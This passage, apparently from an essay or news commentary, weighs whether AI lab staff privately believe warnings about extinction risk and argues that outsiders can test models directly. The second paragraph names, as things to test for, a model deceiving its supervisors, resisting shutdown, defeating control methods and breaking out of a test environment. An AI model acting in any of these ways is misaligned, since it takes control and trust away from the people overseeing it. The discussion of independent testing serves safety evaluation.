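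It would matter more if private messages showed that the engineers who know these systems best think talk of extinction is nonsense. That would be real evidence against the danger, because it would be expert opinion not meant for the public. California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's messages public. So far, though, what has come out mostly suggests that people at the laboratories take the danger seriously in private. Amodei expressed worry about AI in meetings where doing so didn't help his employer, and Coxon says his former colleagues believe the warnings.

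Even those messages would only be opinions, and outsiders can test for themselves whether a model deceives the people who supervise it, whether it resists being shut down, and whether methods that control today's systems still work on stronger ones. If a model breaks out of its test environment, that remains true even if its maker hoped to raise money by reporting it.
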